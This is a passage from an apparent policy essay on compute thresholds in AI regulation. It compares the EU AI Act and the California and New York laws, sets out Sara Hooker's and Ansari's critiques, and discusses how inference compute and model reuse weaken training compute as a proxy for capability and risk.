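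This simplifies to 15^t = 10, so t is about 0.85 years, or 10 months. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would cover the ability for about 18 months, and the EU's 10^25 for three and a half years. The moving threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable by no longer covering older abilities.

The right compute threshold depends on the purpose of the rule. If regulators mainly want to examine new abilities when they first appear, the largest models are the right ones to watch. If they want to keep dangerous actors from getting a particular ability, they need a threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient, and it would soon cover far too many models. Erben and colleagues favor the first purpose. They argue that tracking a particular level of ability becomes harder as efficiency improves, and propose that regulators and expert groups review the threshold regularly.

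A limit set in dollars also allows more compute as chips get cheaper. Under SB 1047's cost condition of $100 million, a developer could have used more compute each year before the law applied. If compute per dollar kept improving at the recent rate of 1.49× a year, that amount would grow far more slowly than training compute at the frontier.

### A first filter and its critics

Because of these weaknesses, Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter. A developer whose model is flagged by mistake would then have to do some extra paperwork and testing, which most of the companies caught by the filter can afford.

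The state laws fit this idea quite well, since they mainly require developers to publish and report information. The EU goes further, because crossing 10^25 FLOP triggers duties to reduce risks and protect the model from theft before any test has shown that the model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pre-training, while California, New York and the EU all include later training. Because post-training is growing so quickly, the broader definition now seems better.

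Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. As Ansari summarizes it, she considers them shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability, which the evidence does not support. She also argues that more compute does not consistently mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore how developers can improve a model's performance while it is running.

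Her objection about stability is largely correct. GPT-4 is above the EU's compute threshold and has an ECI score of 126. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b used less than half the threshold amount, yet score 140 and 141. A regulator that looked only at compute would examine the weakest of the three models and miss the other two. Supporters can reply that GPT-4 was among the best models in the world when it came out, and that regulators would have seen its abilities almost two years before lower-compute models surpassed them. That is a good reason to examine high-compute models early, but it doesn't address the lower-compute models that follow.

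When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, later tests can clear harmless models above it, but nobody is required to test dangerous models below it. The EU partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. California removed a comparable safeguard when it narrowed SB 53 to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold, so its law depends more on compute being a good proxy for risk.

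Inference makes the problem worse because running a model with more compute can make it more capable without adding to its training compute under any of these laws. This is one of four ways Ansari describes, from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold. A developer can also fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, or expand a model that someone has already trained. Not all of these would escape the current rules. The EU, for example, includes the compute behind reused weights, so its definition at least partly covers models built from parts of others.

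Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that normally requires 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough inference. The real trade-off between training and inference compute probably varies greatly by task. Ansari also concludes that the claim "training compute determines capability" is now false at the frontier. This conclusion is right if the claim is taken literally, but training compute can still be a useful predictor of capability, and larger models still tend to be better when other things are equal.

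Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult. A developer knows its training compute before release, but the inference used on a problem depends on the customer and can change with every request. A monitoring system would have to track enormous numbers of requests, which raises privacy concerns that counting training runs does not. Ansari reviews 20 ways to govern AI at the inference stage and finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But none would be adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model.

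For models above the threshold, regulators can account for inference compute by requiring developers to test the models with large amounts of it. The EU's duty to assess risks throughout a model's lifetime gives the Commission a basis for this, because new ways of using a model can raise its risk long after training ends. For models below the threshold, someone first has to notice which ones are unusually capable. Test scores are the obvious way to find them, though a regulator would get the scores later than a compute estimate.
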